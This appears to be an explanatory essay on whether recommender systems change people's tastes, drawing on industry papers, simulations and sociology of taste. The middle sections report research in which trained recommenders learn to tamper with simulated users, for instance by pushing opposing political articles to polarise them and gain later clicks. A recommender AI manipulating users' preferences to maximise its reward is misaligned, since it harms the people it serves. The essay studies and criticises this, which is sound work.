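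The researchers conclude that the system found a taste these users already had. They reason that a single clip is very little exposure for creating a new taste, and that if the clip had merely persuaded or amused people, the effect should have faded once the clips were gone. They also cite the larger rise in celebrity videos among users who had previously seen a moderate number of them, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

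Other details fit this explanation less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6 per cent in the eight weeks after the campaign, much less than games, which is odd if the hidden taste was for celebrities. The recommender also uses the time of day, so people who stayed up later may have seen a different mix partly for that reason.

Discovery is still the likelier explanation for the first response. The following weeks are less clear, because the study's framework takes users' underlying preferences as given and so can't show whether two months of extra games and anime created new tastes. Discovering a taste also doesn't necessarily help the person who has it, and the study leaves open whether users were better off.

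### Exploring on purpose

The campaign made the recommender explore by accident. Companies also explore deliberately, by showing people items whose appeal is uncertain to learn from the response. Some of these recommendations will fail, so exploration makes recommendations worse in the short term. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) describes a four-week experiment on a live platform that cut exploration for some users. The range of items the system could successfully recommend shrank, and fewer people a day had a satisfying visit, judging by predicted survey answers. The harm grew over time, so a shorter test would have understated it.

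A recommender system can explore by predicting which users will be satisfied with an unfamiliar item, rather than by showing it to users at random. In the live experiment in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025), this approach expanded the range of items the system could recommend while making fewer exploratory recommendations, and users were more satisfied with the exploratory recommendations they received.

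*Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026) describes GLIDE, Spotify's recommender for discovering podcasts, which starts from a small language model and generates codes that stand for episodes. A show counts as habitual if the listener has played it for at least ten minutes in the past 28 days, and GLIDE recommends only shows that are not habitual. A written instruction sets whether it looks for shows the listener has tried before or has never played. When the engineers trained a version without this distinction, it favoured shows that people had already tried, because these were more common in the logs.

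The engineers also try to weaken the feedback loop in the training data. They give extra weight to plays from random or exploratory placements, which they consider "cleaner signals" of what people like. They draw examples from several parts of the app, so that no single part learns mainly from its own recommendations, and they limit how many examples a popular episode can supply.

Popularity was still a problem during development. In one round of testing, the version that best predicted logged plays did so by recommending more popular episodes. Human evaluators and an AI judge both preferred a different version, rating it a better match for people's interests. Chaney and colleagues had warned about this kind of test, because a new recommender scores better if it resembles the one that produced the log.

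Spotify then added GLIDE's suggestions to the home pages of some podcast listeners in English-speaking countries for 21 days. These suggestions made up about 34 per cent of the recommendations there. Plays of shows that listeners did not habitually play rose by 5.4 per cent per user, and plays of shows completely new to the listener rose by 14.3 per cent. Overall engagement and satisfaction did not fall during the test.

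D'Amico and colleagues report these increases relative to a starting level they don't give, and playing a show doesn't mean a listener has developed a taste for it. GLIDE also looks for new shows that a listener is likely to play straight away. A system like this could still miss the music that most needs exploration in Knight's model, which is music that listeners turn down at first.

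## Whether recommenders gain by changing tastes

A service that planned months ahead might keep playing a listener music that she turns down at first, because she could come to love it. But such a service could also profit from changing her tastes in ways that do her no good. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that something like this is already happening on social media. He thinks a system that maximizes clicks does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to show people what they already like to click on. He writes that people with extreme political views are more predictable, and that the system therefore pushes users towards the extremes.

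The claim surprised Zach Freitas-Groff, who asked for evidence on an online forum. Posting as zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, he accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do this but doubted that existing ones did. Russell's argument needs four premises:

- Recommendations can change what people like.
- The system's data reveal these changes, so training can pick up on them.
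- Training rewards the system for effects that arrive later.
- Changing tastes brings in more clicks than serving the tastes people already have.

For a system that maximizes clicks, predictability matters only because it brings clicks. A user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but of no use to the system.

### A ten-round example

Suppose a service shows a user one item in each of ten rounds. She clicks on genre A half the time, however often she sees it. She clicks on genre B 30 per cent of the time at first, but each showing raises her chance of clicking by ten percentage points, up to 90 per cent.

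A short-horizon recommender compares 0.5 with 0.3, shows A every time and gets 5.0 expected clicks. A long-horizon recommender shows B every time and gets

0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 6.9

After five rounds the two are level, at 2.5 clicks each. If the user is likely to leave before then, changing her taste loses clicks. Systems that plan ahead also usually give less weight to later clicks. Over these ten rounds, B comes out ahead only if each click counts for at least about 71 per cent as much as a click one round earlier.

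A service couldn't detect B's advantage of 1.9 clicks by comparing one user on each genre, because chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of about 2. With 100 users on each genre, the standard error falls to 0.2 and the advantage is obvious. Real effects are probably much smaller. If B's advantage were a hundredth as large, the service would need a million users on each genre to detect it as clearly. Netflix has run experiments with groups that large, so a big service could detect even a slight effect if it kept showing B for long enough.

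A short-horizon recommender has no incentive to change tastes, but it can cause the same change by accident. If it shows B three times while exploring, her chance of clicking on B reaches 60 per cent. Once the system updates its estimate, it ranks B above A and keeps showing B.

We also can't tell from the clicks whether the change is good for her. The recommender gets 6.9 clicks whether B is jazz, which she enjoys more as she learns to follow it, or a kind of video that she finds harder and harder to stop watching and wishes she had never come across.

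### Incentives that training can reveal

Training a system only on the next response does not always avoid the problem, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour in training, given enough capacity and experience, and hidden if it would not. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. In the ten-round example, an incentive to show B is present, but it is hidden from the short-horizon recommender.

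They tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own past choices. In each round it either cooperates or defects. Defecting adds half a point to its score now but takes away a full point in the next round. A program that learns only from the current round should therefore always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but those that cooperated earned more over time and survived, so large populations often ended up cooperating. Even without this selection, a program trained with Q-learning, a common method, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three out of five runs. The program tended to repeat its last choice, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round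 too, which made cooperating look better than it was.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommender tries to predict which articles people will click on, so it benefits directly from having predictable users. In the simulation, showing an article always increases the user's interest in its topic, and people use the service more if the top article interests them. Selection among 20 copies made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that weaker systems couldn't exploit the chance to change their users.

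Krueger and colleagues say they built the drift into the simulation. They found that changing the training method can increase the drift, even when the goal stays the same. This matters for real services because companies also select among recommenders, as Netflix does when it compares cancellations under different algorithms. If one version keeps more members because it changes their tastes, the company may adopt it without knowing why members stayed, even if the algorithm itself optimizes only one step ahead. This selection is far weaker than in the simulation, which replaced the worst copies every ten steps.

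The researchers tried to fix this by repeatedly moving the copies between environments, so that no copy benefited from its own earlier choices. This mostly worked in the game but failed in the news simulation.

### Showing people the other side first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study recommenders designed to plan ahead using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. "User tampering" means changing what a user thinks or wants to get more engagement later. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. Showing someone jazz because she already likes it isn't tampering, even if she likes it more afterwards.

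In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, each user receives 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user begins with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. Right-wing articles make her more partisan, raising her chance of clicking on left-wing articles to at most 75 per cent. They base this effect loosely on research in which seeing opposing views on social media made people more polarised.

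If the system showed this user only left-wing articles and her views stayed the same, it would get 12 clicks. Suppose that eight right-wing articles were enough to take her to the ceiling. They would bring only 0.8 clicks, but the other 22 articles could then be left-wing and bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The trained system found a strategy of this kind. With a left-wing user, it showed centrist and left-wing articles for about the first quarter of the session, which revealed what type of user she was. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although she seldom clicked on them. In the second half it went back to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, it served the preferences they already had. It used the same approach on users not encountered in training.

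A system that served only present tastes would not spend a quarter of the session on articles that people reject. But the strategy gained little. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got a similar number of clicks. To Kasirzadeh and Evans this makes the result more worrying, because training kept arriving at tampering although safer strategies did about as well. It also means that, in this simulation at least, a company could forbid tampering at little cost. (The crude alternative probably polarised users slightly too, since some of its random articles came from the opposing side.)

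The assumption about opposing views suits politics better than culture, since playing country music to a metal fan probably doesn't make her love metal more. The researchers also used a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually. Large services would need a more complex form without that guarantee. Tampering can therefore be the best strategy in a small simulation, but a commercial system might never find it.

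### Penalizing changes in taste

Carroll, Russell and colleagues propose that companies check for such effects before they release a recommender. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns to infer each user's preferences and predict how those preferences will change. A company can then test a new recommender on this model instead of on real people. The recommender offers a list, the model predicts a choice and updates the preferences, and the process repeats, showing how the recommender would change users' tastes over time.

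The company must then decide which changes to accept. Carroll and colleagues define a "trust region" of changes they consider fairly safe, though they admit it will exclude some harmless ones. Their two reference points are the user's starting preferences and the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations. Choosing an acceptable reference point is partly an ethical question. The penalized recommender gets credit for an item based on how much the user values it now and how much she would have valued it under each reference point. If she now loves prank videos but would have disliked them at the start, they score well by her current preferences and badly by her starting ones.

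The table gives the average total value of the items that simulated users chose, judged in each of these ways.

| Recommender | Judged by users' tastes at the time | Judged by their starting tastes | Judged by their tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

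The long-horizon recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-horizon one, but users were no better off, judged by their starting tastes. The penalty corrected this and reduced engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call the reduction slight, but few companies would agree. The penalized recommender got even less engagement than the short-horizon one, so a company that cared only about engagement would do better not to plan ahead than to plan ahead with the penalty.

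These figures also depend on the company knowing exactly how its users change. When the researchers relied on the trained model instead, the penalized recommender still scored higher than the unpenalized one, but the model overestimated the unpenalized one's score. In one test, it estimated a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. A company could use the method to compare two recommenders, but might seriously underestimate the harm one of them does.

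The simulated users all began with similar tastes and moved towards preferences they expected to be easier to satisfy. Users whose tastes fell in two particular regions chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The method also requires researchers to specify in advance how people choose from a list, given their preferences. It tolerated some error in that specification, but real choices may differ from it more.

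### How far ahead services look

All three simulations assume that recommendations can change tastes. It is easier to check whether training rewards delayed effects, because companies publish papers about it. Spotify's training partly does. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) describe a podcast recommender that optimizes listening over months for hundreds of millions of people. They present it as a departure from the "pervasive industry practice" of optimizing short-term measures.

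If success means engagement over the 60 days after a recommendation, a service must wait two months to learn whether a new show succeeds. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts the 60-day result from the first days of listening and revises the prediction as more data come in. The system beat the alternatives in a live test and is now a core part of Spotify's recommender.

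Imagine that Spotify offers a celebrity interview to 100 people, and 40 play it but never return. It offers a weekly history podcast to another 100, and 20 play it, 8 of whom each hear eight more episodes. The interview gets twice as many first plays, but over two months the history podcast gets 84 plays to the interview's 40. A 60-day reward therefore favours shows that become habits. The reward is the same whether those eight people had always liked history or grew to like it.

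This is still less than Russell's argument describes. Zhang and colleagues distinguish waiting longer to judge a recommendation from planning for how it will affect the same user's response to later ones. Their system only waits longer, and in their mathematical model each user gets just one recommendation. Such a system could favour a podcast that changes people's tastes, but it couldn't plan a sequence in which one kind of show prepares people for another.

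Netflix also says that its new ranking system, described in *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), aims at members' long-term satisfaction and retention "rather than short-term engagement alone". In practice, the company uses plays and thumbs ratings as stand-ins for long-term retention, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), an experimental study of Netflix.

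Another Netflix paper, *GenPage* (2026), explains how this works for a system that builds the whole homepage. A series that a user binges in one night earns a higher reward than a film she watches for ten minutes, and a title she abandons earns a negative reward. Netflix adjusts these rewards through live tests so that they reflect long-term satisfaction, then uses reinforcement learning to maximize their sum over one homepage. The system therefore plans a single page rather than a series of pages over several months. Longer-term effects influence it mainly when Netflix adjusts the rewards, which is a mild version of the selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

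Other systems still optimize only for the short term. Since March 2025, Spotify has used one that sets the balance between content types, such as music and podcasts, within a list of recommendations. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025), the paper on this system, describes its reward as focused on short-term engagement and leaves long-term satisfaction to future work.

At its 2026 investor day, Spotify (2026) said that it was not "focused on maximizing engagement at any cost", because people are less willing to pay for time they regret. A subscription business has some reason to avoid compulsions that its customers resent. But at the same event, an executive said that the free service "builds habits" that prepare listeners to subscribe. In May 2026, Spotify also advertised for an engineer to work on rewards based on "retention and habit formation metrics", according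 to a copy of the advertisement (Spotify, 2026).

### Does planning ahead pay?

*RecoMind* (2025) reports a live test on a video platform with 40 million users. It compared a system that planned for the rest of the session with one that always picked the video most likely to get an immediate response. With planning, users watched 8.85 per cent more videos, and watches of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81 per cent. The gain is substantial, but tastes have little time to change in a single session, so the planning system may simply have put the videos in a better order.

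Gains over longer periods look smaller. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou used reinforcement learning to build lasting relationships between viewers and video makers. In a two-month test on its short-video feed, average watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. Kuaishou considers even this retention gain important, since it represents millions of extra active users. A company of that size could therefore profit from changing tastes very slightly. But the test doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from changed tastes rather than better matching.

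### The simpler explanation

Freitas-Groff thought it would be hard to make people more predictable. He expected any benefit to be too small to detect amid random variation and the much larger gains from showing people what they already like. He also pointed out that a system can profit from introducing someone to a YouTube channel because she will then watch its other videos. Her tastes need not change for this to happen, since she has learned about a new channel.

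A commenter called reallyeli offered a simpler account of Russell's example. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximizes clicks shows it to them. They may become more extreme as a result, but the system would have made the same recommendations if they hadn't. Another commenter, SamClarke, replied that it doesn't matter whether the system "intends" to change anyone, because training will favour whatever strategy works best. This is true, but it leaves open whether the strategy works because it changes people or because it gives them what they already want. To find out, reallyeli suggested asking whether training would select the same recommender if extreme content didn't make people more predictable. Kasirzadeh and Evans use much the same comparison to define tampering.

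Freitas-Groff added that changing someone probably takes repeated recommendations, so the system should gain much more from the clicks on those recommendations than from any later change in behaviour. This objection is strong when the content that changes people is also what they most want to click on now, but weaker in a case like the ten-round example, where the system has to give up early clicks to gain more later.

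Such an early sacrifice would be the best evidence for Russell's claim. A music service would have to keep recommending a style that a listener usually skips, instead of her favourite, because people like her tend to come to like it. But a service can also recommend things people don't yet want because it is exploring their tastes, adding variety or running paid promotions. To tell these reasons apart, researchers would need to know what the system predicted and why it ranked a track so high, and only the company has that information.

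Freitas-Groff suggested an experiment that would give one group a recommender and another group none, then put both in the same environment and see whether the first had become more predictable. He expected to find no effect, and recognized that the experiment couldn't separate changed preferences from new information. *RecoMind*'s test already had two suitable groups, one with a planning system and one without. The platform could have tested Russell's claim by running the test for months, moving everyone to the same recommender afterwards, and checking whether the groups still chose differently.

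### Twenty years of Amazon book ratings

Without such experiments, outsiders have to work with public data. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Jonathan Rystrøm tested whether Amazon had made it harder for readers to change their preferences. In theory, companies profit from predictable customers. If so, Barrier-to-Exit, the effort it takes readers to show that their preferences have changed, should have risen as Amazon's recommender improved.

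Rystrøm used about 51 million book ratings from 1998 to 2018. For each reader and period, he multiplied every rating by how well the book fitted a category and added up the results. If someone gives five stars to a pure thriller and four stars to a book that is half a thriller, her thriller score is 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. He then set thresholds two standard deviations above and below each reader's recent average. A reader counts as having changed her preferences if her score goes from above the upper threshold to below the lower one. Her Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of her scores in between, so scores of 6, 5 and 4 would give 15.

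About 50,000 readers met this definition. After allowing for how much each reader rated and for differences between readers and categories, Rystrøm found that Barrier-to-Exit rose by 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over 20 years. The standard error was 0.1 percentage points, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is much less clear that the recommender caused this, and Rystrøm himself says the study offers no "smoking gun". The data contain no recommendations, and Amazon probably relies more on purchases and browsing than on ratings, which people write largely to help other shoppers. The sample includes only readers with more than 20 ratings and has few observations from the early years. The measure also omits anyone who dropped a category abruptly, because they have no intermediate scores to add up.

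Even a real rise would fit the simpler explanation. If Amazon got better at finding thrillers that a thriller fan would enjoy, she might well take longer to give them up without any change in her taste. The study also has no comparison group of readers who bought books without Amazon's recommendations. Those readers might have become slower to change too, for instance if publishers were putting out more long series.

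## How users and designers shape the system in turn

A reader who is tired of thrillers can buy and rate other books until Amazon changes its suggestions. In the simulations of taste-changing recommenders, users never click in order to change what comes next. On the co-construction account, real users often do, and designers rebuild the system as they learn how people use it. *I Write the Songs*, an essay on TikTok in the magazine Real Life, argues that people who overlook this two-way influence risk either praising the app for magically serving desires that users already had or crediting it with irresistible mind control.

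### Taste as class and taste as practice

In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used surveys from the 1960s to show that taste in music, art and food followed class and education. University teachers were far more likely than manual workers to choose Bach's "Well-Tempered Clavier" as a favourite, and manual workers were more likely to choose the "Blue Danube" waltz. Bourdieu argued that people absorb these preferences at home and at school, along with a sense of what suits people like them. Taste is also useful, because someone who talks easily about Bach shows that she belongs among educated people, which can help her career.

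If Bourdieu was right, nobody comes to Spotify with a purely personal taste that a recommender could serve or corrupt. Webster (2019), in *Taste in the Digital Age*, suggests streaming could disrupt the link between class and music, since it gives people huge catalogues at little or no cost. But a recommender could also strengthen the link. If people with similar schooling play similar records, collaborative filtering will suggest those records to others who listen as they do, even without data on class.

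Antoine Hennion, another French sociologist, thought that Bourdieu portrayed music lovers as too passive, and he treats taste as an activity. Keen listeners choose a recording and a moment to play it, compare it with other recordings, argue about it with friends and play it again, and find out what they like by doing so. Hennion asked people how they listened rather than what they liked, partly because they had absorbed so much sociology that they apologized for their tastes as products of their upbringing.

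Hennion's view differs from preference discovery because he thinks there is no fixed liking to discover. What a listener hears in a record depends on how she has come to listen. His view is closer to consumption capital, except that friends, equipment and habits shape taste along with hours of exposure.

It is more plausible that people's tastes keep changing than that they have none until they start listening. Many users in Kalra's experiment seem to have looked for the posts that their feeds no longer supplied, so they evidently had preferences that didn't depend on the algorithm from day to day.

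### The listeners engineers have in mind

The anthropologist Nick Seaver spent about a decade studying the people who build music recommenders. In the podcast interview *How Technology Shapes Our Tastes*, Cody Kommers summarises Seaver's fieldwork at a company that Seaver gives a fictional name. Its engineers sorted listeners first by "avidity", meaning how much effort they would put into finding music, rather than by age or background. They pictured a pyramid with the "musically indifferent" at the bottom. These were the majority, who wanted to press play and leave the music alone. Above them were casual listeners, then engaged ones, and "musical savants" at the top.

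An engineer whom Seaver calls Peter said that a system that suited one group of listeners might fail with another. The less engaged, "lean-back" listeners mattered most commercially, because there were more of them and they needed more help. Another engineer, Oliver, whose own taste conflicted with his measure of success, complained that "it's hard to recommend shitty music to people who want shitty music".

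Such categories could help produce the behaviour they describe. If a service treats a listener as lean-back and gives her an endless stream with little to read or choose, she has few chances to behave differently, and her listening log will seem to confirm the label. *La producción del usuario por los algoritmos de Netflix* (2018) argues similarly that Netflix's designers encourage certain habits by building the service around the uses they expect. Seaver's fieldwork is good evidence of how engineers think about listeners, but showing that listeners become more passive as a result would take an experiment.

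### Fitting Netflix into daily life

The media scholar Roger Silverstone used the word "domestication" for the way households fit a technology such as television into their routines. Siles and colleagues added that as Costa Ricans fitted Netflix into their lives, the company was trying to fit them into its business. From interviews, the researchers identified five processes in this "mutual domestication".

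One way users shape the system is through personalisation, which includes guarding their profiles. Another is integration, in which they combine recommendations with other reasons to watch. María, a 20-year-old student, was at first reluctant to try the "British Movies" that Netflix suggested, but considered them because her father and grandfather loved British cars. Sofía, a university professor whose viewing log would make her look like a fan of romance, sometimes watched romantic films she thought awful so that she could discuss them in class from a gender-studies perspective.

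Viewers also build rituals around Netflix. Jimena, a freelance consultant, put on shows she had already seen for company while she ate lunch or ironed. Netflix records the device and time of day and adjusts its suggestions, so these habits shape recommendations that can then reinforce them. Viewers also turn private viewing into conversation, a process called "conversion". One woman discussed shows in a WhatsApp group of about ten friends across Latin America and Spain.

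The last process is resistance. Participants complained that the "Latino" category held only soap operas, or that Netflix never showed them its category of gay and lesbian films. A few disguised their location to reach the American catalogue, and Netflix tried to block them. Yet the only reason anyone gave for cancelling a subscription was lack of money.

Users defeated some of Netflix's plans. The company wanted to use friends' viewing to improve its recommendations, so it launched a feature called "Friends" that let people see each other's lists. In 2013 it added "Netflix Social", which showed people on Facebook what others were watching. Few people adopted either feature, and by 2019 Netflix offered only simple tools for sharing titles.

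These interviews reveal things that logs don't record, such as why Sofía watches romances. But each interview took place at a single point in time, so we can't tell how much anyone's taste had changed. Sofía said that Netflix knew her "inside out" because it offered her a category about strong policewomen. The label may have changed how she thought of her taste, or only given her a name for something she already liked.

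### Using recommendations to change oneself

Some people use recommender systems to change their own taste. In *Recommendation systems as technologies of the self*, Karakayalı, Köstem and Galip (2018) studied what people did on last.fm, a music recommendation site that records what its users play. Many users wanted to examine and transform their taste as well as get suggestions. For example, a listener might notice that one band accounts for half her plays and decide to try others.

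The title borrows a term from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used "technologies of the self" for practices by which people work on themselves, such as keeping a diary. Karakayalı and colleagues describe the recommender as an "intimate expert" that accompanies this work. They argue that the same system can support both control by algorithm and creative self-transformation.

This is the most attractive case for co-construction, because the listener herself has chosen to change. It may also be unusual, since people who keep a public record of their listening are probably near the top of the engineers' pyramid. Spotify Wrapped has brought a simpler version of this record to a much larger audience. *Wrap your head around it* draws on interviews with 38 users to examine how Brazilians use these yearly statistics to present their taste to others. People can present their taste without changing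 it, though presenting it may give them a reason to change.

### Whether platforms create their listeners

Robert Prey and Eric Drott, who study music streaming, go further and argue that platforms create a certain kind of listener. The anthropologist Georgina Born sets out their arguments and responds to them in *Recommender systems as cultural technologies* (2022).

Prey examined Spotify and Pandora, an American internet radio service. Both play down fixed facts such as age and treat each listener as having many musical identities, which change with the moment. The same person might be treated as a blues fan on a train and as something else later. In Prey's view, personalised media "do not only 'see' the individual, they enact the individual into being". Drott argues that streaming services encourage listeners to imagine themselves in the same way, as a series of moods and occasions rather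 than as whole people, with different playlists for a morning run, office work and a sleepless night.

Born thinks that this confuses the user a designer imagines with the people who actually use the design, a distinction she takes from the sociologist Madeleine Akrich. Her example is the Roland TB-303, a synthesizer designed to play bass lines for solo guitarists, which went on sale in 1981. It was hard to program, didn't sound much like a bass, and soon ended up in second-hand shops. A Chicago trio called Phuture bought one cheaply, experimented with its controls, and in 1987 released a record that helped to define acid house.

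Born also mentions the philosopher Judith Butler's example of a politician who announces that a new day has arrived. The words don't bring it about, but they may start a series of actions that do. A playlist for insomniacs might work the same way if people began to organize their nights around it. Researchers would have to study listeners to find out whether this happens.

Siles, Martínez-Toledo and Meléndez-Moran (2021) interviewed 25 women in Costa Rica about Netflix recommendations that drew their attention to stories of romantic love. They describe the algorithms as "hailing" the women, or addressing them as a certain kind of female viewer. But Sofía's use of bad films in her teaching shows that being addressed as a lover of romance doesn't turn someone into one.

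Born ends with a doubt about her own reply. Phuture could turn a knob on the TB-303 and hear what happened, but recommenders are opaque and hard to experiment with, so people may have less room to use them in ways their designers never expected. If so, Prey and Drott may be more accurate about recommenders than they would be about synthesizers.

### Liking a song to train the service

People can try to influence a system without understanding it, if they have some theory of how it works. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, call this strategization. In their model, a naive user does whatever she enjoys most now, while a strategic user maximizes her total enjoyment over all the recommendations to come, given her beliefs about the algorithm.

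Suppose a listener would get 3 points of enjoyment from playing a song she is slightly ashamed of, and none from skipping it. She believes that if she plays it, the service will follow it with similar songs, which would give her 1 point each instead of the usual 1.5. If she plans to hear four more songs, playing it gives her 3 + 4 = 7 points and skipping it gives her 4 × 1.5 = 6, so she plays it. If she plans to hear ten more, playing it gives her 13 points and skipping it gives her 15, so she skips a song she likes. The service will probably infer that she doesn't like it.

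To test whether people behave like this, Cen and colleagues built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking and skipping songs. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told a third of them that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would pay more attention to how long they spent on each song. The rest got no such information. The player actually chose every song at random, so any difference between the groups had to come from what people believed.

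People in the "likes" group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the "time" group. People who had no information fell about halfway between the two groups. The instructions for the "time" group didn't mention likes, so its members seem to have inferred that likes mattered less.

The researchers had also told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general public likes. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these participants were giving up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm more quickly.

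Information about the algorithm affected participants about equally whether or not they expected recommendations. This fits the explanation poorly, because if people press "like" to get better recommendations, the information should matter most to those who expect some. Cen and colleagues call the result surprising and suggest that people may carry over habits from services they already use. Some participants may also have taken the description of the algorithm as a hint about what to do. The effect of promising recommendations is better evidence that people act strategically, because no participant knew that others had been told something different, but the promise may also have made people more interested in the task.

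Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. They had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times, and on average it counted 47 per cent of people as clearly strategic, though this figure is very rough because the standard deviation was 19 percentage points. One participant hated a song by the rock band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands. Another avoided liking songs by artists who had made only one kind of song the participant enjoyed. A third played videos they disliked and left the room, to stop YouTube from "pigeonholing" them.

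Strategic behaviour can mislead a company that compares two algorithms. If a new algorithm attracts more likes, its recommendations may be better, or they may be worse and users may be pressing "like" more often to correct them. The experiment supports only half of the co-construction account. People adapt to what they think the system is doing, but Cen and colleagues did not test whether adapting gets people better recommendations or changes what they enjoy.

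### Telling the service directly

Spotify's Taste Profile could remove some of this guesswork. Hypebot reports that in September 2026, after a test in New Zealand, Spotify began offering a trial version to paying subscribers in the United States aged 18 and over. It gives each listener a short summary of how Spotify interprets her listening. She can type what she wants more or less of on her home page, such as contemporary jazz or music for an early run, and later edit or delete the note. Spotify says changes typically appear within a few hours.

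One sentence might save the ambient listener weeks of skipping tracks. She could also ask for a style she has never played, an interest her listening history wouldn't show. But Spotify treats her note as guidance, so she can't set a binding rule such as "never show", and the company still decides how much weight to give her words relative to her plays.

Hypebot gives no figures on how many people use the feature or how well it works, but Seaver's pyramid suggests that keen listeners will use it most. Likewise, in the music-player experiment, the prospect of recommendations raised the number of likes and dislikes by 4.7 among people who used music services more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among the others. The increase was at least as large among participants over 35 as among younger ones, so the main divide may be interest in music rather than age.

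This would make the feature hard to judge from ordinary records. If people who write notes go on to explore more genres than people who don't, the notes may have helped, or people who were already about to explore may have been the ones who wrote them. Spotify could find out by giving the feature to a random half of its subscribers and comparing everyone in that half, including those who never opened it, with everyone in the other half.

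### Fans who feel they know less

Recommendations may also weaken the activities through which people develop taste. In *The Effect of Personalized Content in Media Entertainment on Engagement*, Lee and Johar (2025) report eleven experiments on whether personalised music and videos make people want to talk about music and videos in general.

In one study, 234 Spotify users each heard eight clips. Half heard clips from their own Discover Weekly, a playlist of new songs that Spotify selects for each user. The other half heard clips from the playlist of another participant with similar taste, and knew that it was someone else's, so the same songs were personalized for one listener and not for the other. People who didn't consider music an important part of who they were became keener to discuss it after hearing their own playlist, while people for whom music was very important became less keen.

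A second experiment compared Discover Weekly with songs popular among people of the listener's age and sex. Those who listened several times a day were less willing to post about their favourite musician after hearing their Discover Weekly playlist (5.09 against 5.99 on a nine-point scale). Less frequent listeners showed no clear difference.

Lee and Johar argue that personalised content makes people enjoy a field more but feel less sure that they know it. When a system searches 100 million tracks for someone, she may doubt that she could have found the good ones herself. She also hears less music she dislikes, so she has fewer chances to work out why she dislikes it. In an experiment with 324 Americans, those who watched short videos chosen to match their preferences rated their knowledge of online videos about 9 per cent lower than either people who watched standard videos or people who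 watched none.

This loss of confidence affected casual viewers as much as enthusiasts. In a later experiment, low confidence also made casual listeners and committed fans less eager to talk about music, by about the same amount. Enjoyment made casual listeners more eager to talk but had little effect on fans, so it did little to offset the fans' loss of confidence.

If Hennion is right that people form tastes partly by comparing and arguing, less conversation among fans matters even when the recommendations are excellent. A fan may go on liking the same records while losing some of the habits that made her a good judge of them. Nobody has shown that this happens. Lee and Johar had people spend a few minutes with music or video, or write about a past experience, and soon afterward measured what they said they wanted to do. They point out that the effect on fans could be temporary, and that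 more conversation among casual listeners could make up for less among fans.

### Can the account be wrong?

The co-construction account may fit any outcome, which makes it hard to imagine an interview that would have counted against mutual domestication. If a viewer follows Netflix's suggestion, Siles and colleagues can say that the platform is domesticating her. If she rejects it, they can call that resistance and add that Netflix uses resistance to improve its profile of her.

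A defender could reply that the account is a guide to what researchers should look for. Siles (2024), in *Mutual Domestication*, recommends it as a way to study how people's influence over technology moves in cycles and meets friction. A guide can be useful without predicting anything, and this one led researchers to ask about the sister's soap operas and the terrible romances. But if the account is only a guide, it doesn't compete with the other two, because it can't explain why the ambient listener now plays ambient music every day.

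It makes a real claim once we ask how much each side moves. Suppose the listener would like ambient music to be 20 per cent of what she hears, but it makes up 80 per cent of her recommendations. Each week, her taste moves a fraction *b* of the way towards the recommendations, and they move a fraction *a* of the way towards her taste:

new taste = old taste + *b* × (old recommendations − old taste)

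new recommendations = old recommendations + *a* × (old taste − old recommendations)

If *a* and *b* are small, the two eventually meet at

(20*a* + 80*b*) / (*a* + *b*) per cent

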